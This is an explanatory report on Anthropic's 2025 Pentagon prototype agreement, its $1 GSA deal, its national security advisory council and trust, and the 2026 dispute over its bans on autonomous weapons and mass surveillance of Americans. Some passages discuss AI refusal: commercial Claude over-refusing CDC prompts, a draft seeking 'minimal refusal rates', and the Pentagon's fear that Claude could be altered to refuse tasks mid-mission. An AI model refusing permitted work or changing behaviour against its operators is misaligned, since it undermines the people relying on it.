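# Anthropic's National Security Advisory Council and Its 2025 Pentagon and GSA Contracts

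## The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with four AI companies

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops artificial intelligence. Its main product, Claude, is a large language model, a program that has learned language patterns from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, analyse documents and write computer code. With access to other software, Claude can also act as an "agent" and carry out a task with little further instruction.

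In July 2025 the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years to build prototypes. In August the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, announced an agreement that let all three branches have Claude for $1 (GSA, 2025). Anthropic formed an advisory council of former senators and security officials the same month. The Pentagon cancelled its agreement in 2026 after a dispute over two uses of Claude that Anthropic would not permit.

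### Claude in government before July 2025

US intelligence and defense agencies had already been using Claude since 2024, Judge Rita Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to put frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) on the government's classified networks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

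Anthropic did much of this work through other companies. In November 2024, it partnered with Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to military and intelligence agencies, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to bring Claude into secure government systems, according to R&D World. Palantir built Claude into software its customers already used on classified networks, and they used Claude to sort through large volumes of complex data.

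In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a separate line of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers, again through partners' platforms. Anthropic disclosed the models publicly in June in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). Only people who work in classified environments can use them. The models refuse less often when given classified material and are better at understanding the languages and document types that intelligence analysts handle. Anthropic suggested uses from strategic planning to threat assessment.

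In June the GSA and the Pentagon cleared Claude for the most sensitive grades of unclassified cloud work. In the week before the July award, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory in California, said it would give more than 10,000 scientists and other staff access to Claude for research that includes nuclear deterrence.

Sales through partners are hard to trace in public spending data. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service checked USAspending.gov, the government's spending database, and found only one contract with Anthropic, a State Department award of $18,960.

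### What the Pentagon promised to pay

The July deal was a prototype "other transaction agreement". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes this as a flexible but legally binding instrument that the Pentagon uses to fund research and prototypes outside some of the rules for traditional contracts. For example, HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, a commercial copy of the federal data, lists Anthropic's agreement as exempt from government cost accounting standards and not required to include a subcontracting plan. It also lists the award as competed.

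A prototype agreement can also lead to a larger sale. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) includes an example from an unrelated field. The Navy gave Booz Allen Hamilton a contract worth up to $96 million for wireless networks on ships, without competition, under an exception for production work that follows a prototype developed under an other transaction agreement. For a company with a good prototype, the chance to win a production contract this way may matter more than the prototype money.

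The $200 million is the most the Pentagon may spend under the agreement, and it does not oblige the Pentagon to spend anything. The government is legally committed only to the sum "obligated". *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), the Department of Defense's daily list of large awards, lists Anthropic's agreement with a value of $200,000,000 and an obligation of $1,999,998. The other three companies' agreements have the same two figures.

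| Company | Agreement number | Date of notice | Ceiling | Obligated at award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | June 16, 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| Google | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | July 14, 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| Anthropic | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | July 14, 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| xAI (as AIQ Phase LLC) | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | July 14, 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
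| **Total** | | | **$800,000,000** | **$7,999,992** |

So the Pentagon gave itself permission to spend $800 million and committed just under $8 million, or one percent. (The notice never mentions xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The identification of AIQ Phase rests on matching the notices against the Pentagon's own list of the four winners, which leaves no other candidate.)

HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* puts the total for OpenAI at $1,999,999 as of March 31, 2026, only one dollar more than the original amount. The records for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase date from August 2025, so they would not show any later payments. The Intercept, an investigative news outlet, obtained contract papers in 2026, but its reporting on them gives the ceilings and no payment figures. The government blacked out large parts of the papers, including its descriptions of work that it added later. The best-supported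 figure for Anthropic is therefore the original $1,999,998.

Press and official accounts often blur the difference between a contract's headline value and the amount it guarantees. The Congressional Research Service wrote of $200 million "awarded" to Anthropic and judged even that small beside the company's revenue, which was running at $14 billion a year in February 2026. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted the first of the four awards with big Pentagon technology deals that guarantee only a small share of their headline value. But with one percent up front, the award looks much more like those deals than an exception to them.

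News coverage also conflicted with the official notices on the type of contract. The Pentagon labelled the four AI awards "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction" agreements, and used the "indefinite-delivery" label for several other awards on the same day's list. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* nevertheless called the four deals indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, under which an agency places orders as needs arise. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* predicted that the companies would compete for such orders.

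### Whether OpenAI's June award belongs to the set

OpenAI received its award four weeks before the others. Washington Technology reported the July awards to all four companies and then mentioned "a similar contract" for OpenAI in June, so readers could think OpenAI held two contracts, which would bring the four companies' combined ceiling to $1 billion.

OpenAI's June award and the other three companies' July awards were part of the same effort. The June notice matches the July notices almost word for word, and its agreement number comes directly before Google's. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award, an official told Breaking Defense that partnerships with other frontier AI companies would follow "in the coming weeks". A month later, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* described OpenAI's contract as the first of the effort and the other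 three companies as additions to it.

Sources differ on the length of the agreements. All four notices estimate completion in July 2026, after about a year, but Anthropic announced a two-year term. The spending record for Anthropic's agreement matches that term, with dates from July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027. OpenAI's record initially showed an end date in June 2026, which the Pentagon later extended by a year.

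### The July 14 announcement

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon created in 2022 by merging several earlier AI offices, made the four awards. CDAO (2025) said they were for developing "agentic AI workflows", which are chains of tasks that AI agents carry out partly by themselves, across a range of missions. Doug Matty, the office's chief, said the areas included warfighting, intelligence and business systems. The office called its approach "commercial-first", meaning it would adapt products companies already sold before building its own. It did not explain what each company would make.

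Anthropic was somewhat more specific about its own part and listed three kinds of work:

- finding out, with Pentagon staff, where frontier AI would help most, and then building working prototypes and fine-tuning them (giving them further training) on Pentagon data;
- working with defense experts to anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and to reduce the danger;
- exchanging technical insights, performance data and feedback from operations, to speed up what it called responsible adoption.

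Critics immediately asked how the Pentagon had checked the models. The question was more pressing because xAI's chatbot Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in the week before the award (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). DefenseScoop asked the CDAO how it had established before the awards that the four companies' models were safe for military work. An official replied that the Pentagon would assess opportunities and risks during prototyping and was following "risk management practices", but declined to give more detail.

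Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had led one of the CDAO's predecessors, thought this was a missed chance to promise proper testing together with the companies. He also wanted to know whether they had handed over their model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, since a government with the weights can examine a model far more closely. Anthropic said it does not share them.

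### What the released contracts contain

The text of the agreements was not public for more than a year. In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, covering the four original agreements and later amendments. The outlet obtained the documents by suing under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

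The stated aim of the prototypes is to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. All four agreements share language on refining models step by step for areas including intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

Every agreement also has a two-way "information sharing" provision. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies give their opinion of those plans and brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and where they expect the technology to go. Some of the briefings are classified. Google took on the extra duties of briefing the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and leading seminars on responsible use. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies were to join "tabletop exercises", in which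 participants talk and play through a realistic scenario.

This is much more than a software purchase, though Anthropic had hinted at most of it in its public list. The company had mentioned an exchange of insights and data and advertised its skill in risk forecasting.

Risk forecasting has drawn sharper criticism than any other duty in the agreements. The companies agreed to hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting what dangers their own future products might bring. The Pentagon wrote in the contracts that it asked the companies because they have advanced methods for such forecasts and a clear view of the next wave of models, and that their help would let it "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks.

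Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, rejects this. Khlaaf told The Intercept that a company reporting on the dangers of its own product has a conflict of interest, and that letting companies decide what counts as a risk in matters of life and death is a "subversion of democratic processes". Khlaaf added that the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and tend to focus on risks that flatter the companies, such as an AI arms race or human extinction, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. Khlaaf had also argued for independent assessment in July 2025, telling DefenseScoop that such checks have long been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems and usually take much longer than the Pentagon had spent on these awards. Even an experiment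 could do harm, Khlaaf argued, because outsiders may be able to extract military data from a model fine-tuned on it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The Pentagon's reason is sound as far as it goes, since a company knows more than any outsider about a model it has yet to release. Khlaaf's objection applies if the forecasts replace outside testing, and the published extracts do not show whether they do. In a court brief, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the government puts every model through "rigorous and multilayered" testing and approval before deployment. That would answer much of the objection, but Anthropic is a supplier and made the claim in a lawsuit, and the CDAO did not make the same claim when it had the chance in 2025.

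Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow who studies AI in armed conflict, told The Intercept that the papers appear to be the first explicit account of how closely the companies and the Pentagon work together, with engineers "in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Goodfriend also found it hard to reconcile Anthropic's and OpenAI's talk of firm limits on autonomous weapons with their earlier contracts to work on "autonomous systems".

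The documents support Goodfriend's claim about closeness. The published text supports the second charge less well. "Autonomous systems" includes supply drones and software agents as well as weapons, and a company could work on such systems while refusing to let its model choose whom to kill. Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot check which kind of system the Pentagon meant.

One of the papers, a later amendment to OpenAI's agreement, may be a draft. It describes models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that seldom turn down a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The Pentagon and OpenAI now both call it a draft. The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and no page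 was marked as a draft, so other pages might be drafts too. The risk is smaller for the passages above that appear in all four agreements, because the same mistake would have had to happen four times.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic supplies Claude under a usage policy, which lists the purposes for which customers agree not to use the model. Pentagon users had their own version, which included a government addendum. According to Anthropic's brief, this version prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, "among other things". Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's terms had contained these two restrictions "at all times", so they were in force when the parties signed in July 2025.

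Anthropic had loosened its terms in other areas. The district court found that the version for the Pentagon's platform partners had fewer restrictions than the commercial policy and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. That finding describes the terms as of January 2026. Some of these permissions may be older, but the court did not say they were in place when the agreement was signed.

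It is also unclear where the two restrictions were written down. The court described them as part of the usage policy, and The Intercept quotes no clause on either subject from the July agreement. Anthropic wrote in its brief that it has never offered a customer a model without a usage policy, so the policy probably covered the prototype work too.

The policy is separate from the model's own refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem. Claude Gov refuses fewer prompts of this sort because Anthropic trained it differently. The two restrictions, by contrast, are promises by the Pentagon that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but the scoring cannot block or change an answer, and Anthropic cannot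 see the scores or directly observe how the military uses the model.

Anthropic says the Pentagon "did not object" to these terms when it began using Claude Gov. Consistent with that account, the Pentagon's security agency finished an 18-month vetting of Anthropic and granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the restrictions were in place. OpenAI also set conditions. When it won the first of the four awards, an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that all military uses would have to follow the company's policies, which then prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons.

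## August 2025: the one-dollar offer and the advisory council

On August 12, 2025, four weeks after the Pentagon's July notice, the GSA announced a deal with Anthropic offering Claude to federal agencies for $1. The deal was part of OneGov, the GSA's programme of government-wide agreements made directly with technology companies. On August 27, Anthropic named eleven former senators, officials and congressional advisers to a new National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council.

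### How the one-dollar deal worked

Each participating agency would pay $1 for up to a year's use of two products, according to the GSA, though news reports often put the price as $1 for the whole government. The products were Claude for Enterprise, the version for large organisations, and Claude for Government, which agencies could use for sensitive unclassified work at "FedRAMP High", the strictest level of the federal security standard for cloud services. The GSA mentioned that level only for Claude for Government, so an agency with sensitive data had a reason to prefer it. Both products are separate from Claude Gov, the line for classified networks.

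The dollar also bought new model versions as Anthropic released them, and technical help with fitting Claude into an agency's daily work.

Executive agencies could order through the GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of suppliers whose prices and terms the GSA has already negotiated. The GSA had added Claude shortly before. Anthropic told agencies in *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude* that the listing would spare them much of the usual procurement work, and promised "unique pricing" to come. Congress and the courts had to approve the use of Claude first, then order through their own contract vehicles (standing agreements under which an institution can buy). "All three branches" therefore described who was allowed to buy Claude, whether or not they had bought it.

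PYMNTS's *Anthropic Offers Claude to US Government Workers for $1* noted that OpenAI had offered the same price a week earlier, but only to the executive branch. OpenAI's product was ChatGPT Enterprise. Amazon Web Services had just offered the government $1 billion in cloud credits, Quartz reported. The GSA was signing OneGov deals with sellers including Google, Adobe, Salesforce and Oracle, at what Washington Technology's *GSA and Anthropic ink deal for Claude AI across all government branches* called a "breakneck pace". The GSA described Anthropic's agreement as the first of its kind, which was true of its reach across the branches but not of its price.

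### The case for a nominal price, and the worry about it

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said the government should not have to choose between capability and affordability. An agency that wants to try an expensive new tool may have to wait for the next budget, and it has to guess the benefits before using the tool. At $1, it can start immediately and decide later whether the tool is worth a higher price.

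The drawback comes in the second year, when staff have learned the product and built their procedures around it, and changing supplier has become costly. Anthropic's technical help, though useful, would make that happen sooner. Washington Technology reported that the $1 contract would expire after one year, and the GSA's announcement included no price for the year after.

Agencies had some protection. The GSA presented the deal as support for M-25-22, a White House memorandum on buying AI that directs agencies to guard against vendor lock-in. Executive agencies could also fall back on the negotiated catalogue prices. The rival offers were probably worth more than either protection, because an agency that pays $1 each to two suppliers can compare them and need not depend on one. No agency had to renew at full price, since the government ended the deal in 2026, before its one-year term was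 up.

The number of agencies that took up the offer is unknown, and the GSA gave no figures when it announced the deal. Anthropic's near-absence from federal spending records is weak evidence of low use, because even a hundred participating agencies would have paid only $100 in total.

### The eleven members of the council

Anthropic (2025) said the council would help it support the United States and "closely allied democracies" in keeping a lasting technological advantage. All eleven members had worked in Congress or the executive branch. The table gives each member's main qualifying office and the other positions Anthropic listed at the time. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* reprinted the biographies.

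| Member | Main qualifying office | Background | Other positions in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Blunt | Senator for Missouri; member of the Select Committee on Intelligence | Republican | Boards of Nightwing (cybersecurity) and Tenet Healthcare; chairman of Leadership Strategies at HB Strategies |
| Richard Fontaine | Foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain | Republican | Head of the Center for a New American Security; trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust; Trilateral Commission |
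| Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | First Trump administration | Head of Wolverine Global |
| Josh Hodges | National security adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson | Republican; first Trump administration | VEON (telecoms); U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
| Patrick Shanahan | Acting Secretary of Defense | First Trump administration | Head of Spirit AeroSystems; boards of Leidos and CAE |
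| David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA | Obama and Biden administrations | Lecturer at Yale Law School |
| Christopher Fonzone | General counsel to the Director of National Intelligence | Obama and Biden administrations | None listed |
| Jill Hruby | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | Biden administration | None listed |
| Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer | Democratic | Hoover Institution; Special Competitive Studies Project; U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
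| Jon Tester | Senator for Montana; chairman of the Appropriations Subcommittee on Defense | Democratic | University of Chicago; MSNBC analyst |
| Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency | Career official | None listed |

That makes five people with Republican or first-Trump-administration backgrounds, five with Democratic ones, and Luber, who spent 38 years in the civil service. Anthropic called the group bipartisan but did not label members by party, and a few of these placements are approximate. Fontaine counts as Republican because he worked for McCain, although he now runs a think tank that works with both parties. Shanahan spent three decades at Boeing before joining the Pentagon during Trump's first administration.

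The council is balanced between the parties by role as well as in total. Anthropic picked one former senator from each party, one adviser to a congressional leader from each party, and two heads of the agency that looks after the nuclear weapons stockpile, one from each administration. Whichever party was in power, the company would have somebody who had recently done the relevant job for that party.

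The range of professions is much narrower. Anthropic's biographies of the members list careers in intelligence, defense, nuclear security, law and budgets. None lists a career in AI research or civil liberties work, even though mass surveillance of Americans was one of the two Pentagon uses that Anthropic prohibited. As a former intelligence lawyer, Fonzone was probably the closest to that subject.

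### Tasks and powers

Anthropic gave the council three tasks:

- to help find and develop "high-impact applications" of AI in areas such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research;
- to deepen the company's partnerships with public institutions;
- to support industry standards that would encourage a "race to the top", Anthropic's phrase for companies competing to be more responsible.

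The first two tasks are about getting the government to use more of Anthropic's technology. Only the third relates to restraint, and it concerns standards for the industry in general. Anthropic did not ask the council to review its contracts, its usage policy or particular military uses of Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the members as guiding how the company deploys its models in defense work, which is more than Anthropic had said.

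The announcement, as Intelligence Community News carried it, also does not mention pay, length of service, how often the members would meet, or whether anyone outside the company would see their advice. It does not mention a veto either, and there is no reason to suppose the council has one, since companies are free to ignore the advice of their advisory councils.

Pay and conflicts of interest are the more serious gaps, because several members had other employers in the same market. Leidos, where Shanahan was a director, is one of the largest technology contractors to the US government. Depending on the project, it could be Anthropic's partner, customer or competitor. Blunt's seat at Nightwing raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Hodges and Kuiken also served on a commission that advises Congress about the security risks of economic ties with China, a subject in which any American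 AI company has a stake. Anthropic disclosed all these positions but did not say what would happen when a member's advice touched on one of them.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, another outside body, has much more power than the advisory council. It selects members of Anthropic's board of directors and, as the company explained when Fontaine joined the trust, advises the board and management on the benefits and risks of advanced AI. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and no trustee has a financial stake in Anthropic.

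The trust has five seats, holds a special class of stock and appoints a majority of the board, according to the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Four seats were filled at the time. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, held one of them, and Anthropic described the trust he was joining as a body that "works to hold Anthropic to its mission".

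As a council member, Fontaine could therefore only try to persuade the people who run Anthropic, but as a trustee he could also help to replace them. He was supposed to help the company expand its government work while also helping to choose the directors who oversee that work. The two roles may be compatible, since a trustee who understands the government business may supervise it better. But the trust's claim to independence rests partly on its members having nothing to gain from the company's sales. Anthropic did not say whether council members received fees or shares. If they did, Fontaine would have needed an exemption from one rule or the other.

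### Expertise, contracts or closeness to the security establishment

Anthropic presented the council as a source of expertise, and its membership makes this believable. Few people outside government know how a nuclear weapons laboratory or a signals intelligence agency would use a language model, or which uses would be dangerous. Gordon-Hagerty and Hruby had both led the agency that oversees Lawrence Livermore, which had made Claude available to its staff in July. In its Pentagon agreement that same month, Anthropic committed to forecasting how adversaries might misuse AI, and Luber and Cohen had spent years dealing with such adversaries.

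Others saw the council as a sales effort. Tom's Hardware called it Anthropic's way of "locking in its place" in a lucrative market, and said the company could gain steady contracts and influence over public standards but risked alienating some users. Reuters reported more neutrally that Anthropic wanted to deepen its ties with Washington and allied governments, and that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a similar council.

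Considerable evidence supports the commercial reading. Two of the council's three tasks amount to finding more work for Claude. Anthropic's biography of Shanahan highlights his knowledge of defense acquisition, and its biography of Tester says he oversaw $800 billion in defense and intelligence spending. Blunt had chaired an advisory board at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps. Anthropic has pitched its technology to that agency, according to The American Conservative's *The Big Problem with Anthropic’s ‘AI Safety’ Brand*. No evidence connects Blunt to the pitch, but a company that hires its customers' former leaders as advisers can expect their connections to be useful. However, the council cannot explain the Pentagon award or the GSA offer, because both came before it.

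Tom's Hardware also argued, less convincingly, that Anthropic recruited former energy and intelligence officials partly to secure access to computing power. The two members from the Department of Energy had run its nuclear weapons programme, and by the article's own account Anthropic got its computing from Amazon, which had invested $8 billion in the company, and from Google. The article also quoted the Center for a New American Security on the national importance of computing power without disclosing that the think tank's head sat on the council.

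Harsher critics, on both the left and the right, say that Anthropic already belongs to the security establishment. Jacob Davis argued this in *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026), which the socialist magazine Jacobin published on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Davis's main target is the trust. Anthropic says it picks trustees for their ability to promote the interests of humanity, so its choices, including Fontaine, show what it thinks those interests are. Davis points to Fontaine's think tank and to the Trilateral Commission, a private club of officials, executives and academics from North America, Europe and East Asia. He sees the appointment as a sign that Anthropic, the security establishment and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) are growing together.

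The American Conservative, at the other end of the political spectrum, reached a similar conclusion. It relied on the independent journalist Jack Poulson, who had uncovered a booklet from a closed workshop in 2023. At the workshop, Anthropic staff and senior CIA officials discussed how Western security agencies could use language models. One of the organisers was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Kuiken was advising by 2025, and Cohen was the CIA's deputy director at the time of the workshop. The article does not mention the council, and nothing indicates that either man attended. Still, the overlap suggests that Anthropic recruited from circles it had known for at least two years.

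Davis is right to concentrate on the trust, because one seat there has more power than all eleven on the council. Davis's inference from a single trustee to the whole company is weaker, because Bernanke is an economist and the prospectus lists national security as only one of four fields in which the trustees should have expertise.

Anthropic spent much of 2026 fighting the Pentagon in court, which counts against the idea that its security connections had made it obedient to the Pentagon. But the dispute doesn't rebut the two critics, who place Anthropic in the establishment, unless "the establishment" means the officials in office at the time. Many former admirals, service secretaries and intelligence chiefs took Anthropic's side, roughly as Davis's account would predict.

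### The council's record to December 2026

When Anthropic announced the council, it said it looked forward to naming more members "in the coming months". By early December 2026, no later appointments, departures, published advice or statements by the council as a body had come to light. Individual members may have spoken about Anthropic at events or in interviews that drew little notice.

The Pentagon's move in early 2026 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk was the most natural occasion for a statement. Thirty-five people signed a letter on March 5 asking Congress to step in, but none of the eleven council members did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) reproduced the letter with all the names. About half of the signers had backgrounds in defense, intelligence or government, as the council members did, and they included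 a former CIA director, three former service secretaries and five retired admirals. Others led advocacy groups, a technology company and a teachers' union.

It is unclear whether any council member signed either of the court briefs that former national security officials filed in support of Anthropic. A group of former senior officials filed the first in April 2026. The Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) names eight signers from the society, none of them on the council, but does not give the full list. In October, more former officials supported the company's request for a rehearing, but Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* identifies only Leon Panetta, a former head of the CIA and the Pentagon.

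Paul Scharre, executive vice president of Fontaine's think tank, was less reserved. At a panel in March, he called the designation contradictory because the Pentagon had used Anthropic's tools in its operations in Iran, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump’s ‘Messy Public Breakup’* (2026). Neither Scharre nor another panellist, Jack Shanahan, sits on the council. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had criticised the July awards, is easy to confuse with Patrick Shanahan.

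Zachary Groz reported in The American Prospect that by August 2026 Anthropic was advertising for a head of national security sales, at up to $700,000 a year, to win business from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Anthropic did not answer questions about how it would pursue that business, and Groz's article does not mention the council.

The members' apparent silence does not necessarily mean they disagreed with the company. A lawyer collecting signatures in support of Anthropic would have had good reason to look elsewhere, because its own advisers make poor independent witnesses. Members who were directors of defense contractors also had something to lose by criticising the Pentagon in public. The members may have been active in private, where advisers are usually most useful, but Anthropic has published nothing that would let an outsider tell.

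## How the Pentagon agreement broke down, January to March 2026

The July 2025 agreement ended because Anthropic refused to sign a later contract. During the prototype work, the Pentagon and the four companies negotiated amendments to their agreements. The Intercept reported that in those talks Anthropic turned down a follow-up deal for classified networks because the deal lacked the company's two restrictions. Nobody disputed the original text, and the military could already use Claude on classified networks through Palantir, so the argument was mainly about the terms for the next stage.

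### The demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) dates the start of the dispute to September 2025, when the two sides were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

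Starting on December 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. The emails were respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general policy in an AI strategy memorandum, one of three that Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarised for defense contractors. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes the memorandum as telling the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The memorandum also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. Defense One (2026)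 explained that AI would then have to meet only the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general. The memorandum applied to every supplier and made an exception for Anthropic much harder to grant.

### Anthropic's question about the Maduro operation

On January 3, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The military used Claude during the operation, according to two sources cited in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). Soon afterwards, an Anthropic employee and a Palantir executive had a conversation that the two sides describe very differently.

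In the Pentagon's version, which officials gave to Fox News, an Anthropic executive asked the Palantir executive whether the raid had involved Claude, in a way that suggested Anthropic might disapprove. This alarmed the Palantir executive, who told the Pentagon. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* placed the exchange at one of the companies' regular check-ins. Michael later said on a podcast that the military's reliance on Anthropic had shocked him (Fortune, 2026).

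Anthropic called the inquiry routine. Amodei told Hegseth that the company had raised no concerns with Palantir and had not discussed the raid beyond "standard operating conversations", according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

Both versions allow for a conversation in which the raid came up, but they differ on what the Anthropic employee meant. Judge Lin found nothing in the government's court papers to show whether the employee had doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use of Claude in the raid, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to it. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic would interfere with a mission, though officials who had just discovered how much they depended on one supplier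 may have been sincerely worried. The episode cannot have started the dispute, because the Pentagon had already been demanding "all lawful uses" for months.

### The ultimatum and the refusal

By mid-February both sides were arguing in public. Amodei had published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject in an interview with the New York Times. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". A senior official told Axios that "everything's on the table", including a complete break (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Another told Fox News that the Pentagon might make all its suppliers certify that they did not use Anthropic's models.

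Hegseth met Amodei in Washington on February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

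Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and promised to help it switch.

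### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument is about who answers for military decisions. Michael held that the government should have the final say on how it uses the technology, a person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Unlike a supplier's executives, officials answer to the president, Congress and the courts for what the military does. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

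Somebody also has to decide when a restriction applies, such as whether a particular search counts as mass surveillance or whether a drone with a human supervisor is autonomous, and a commander may have little time to wait for the answer. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to a restriction. Anthropic denies ever seeking a role in approving operations. The company could have considered an offer of exceptions flexible while the Pentagon took it as a veto.

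The Pentagon's second argument was that Claude might refuse a task mid-mission. Michael wrote in a March 2 memorandum that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has deployed it, and a deployed model does not change by itself. The worry is more plausible for the next model, which Anthropic could train to refuse certain work before delivering it. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later ruled for the government, wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" such a change in Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

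But that fear does little to justify the contract term. Government lawyers told Judge Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If so, a promise of "all lawful uses" would not have removed the danger. Testing each new model, which the Pentagon already does, would help more. The demand therefore has to be justified by the argument about accountability.

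### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two restrictions. On weapons, Amodei argued that current models are "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets with no human involved, and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and he thought fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to national defense. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

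This is a technical objection about today's models, and the maker of a model knows a lot about how it fails. The Pentagon could reply that it runs its own evaluations and can judge reliability for itself. A ban that lapsed once models passed an agreed test would have partly satisfied both sides.

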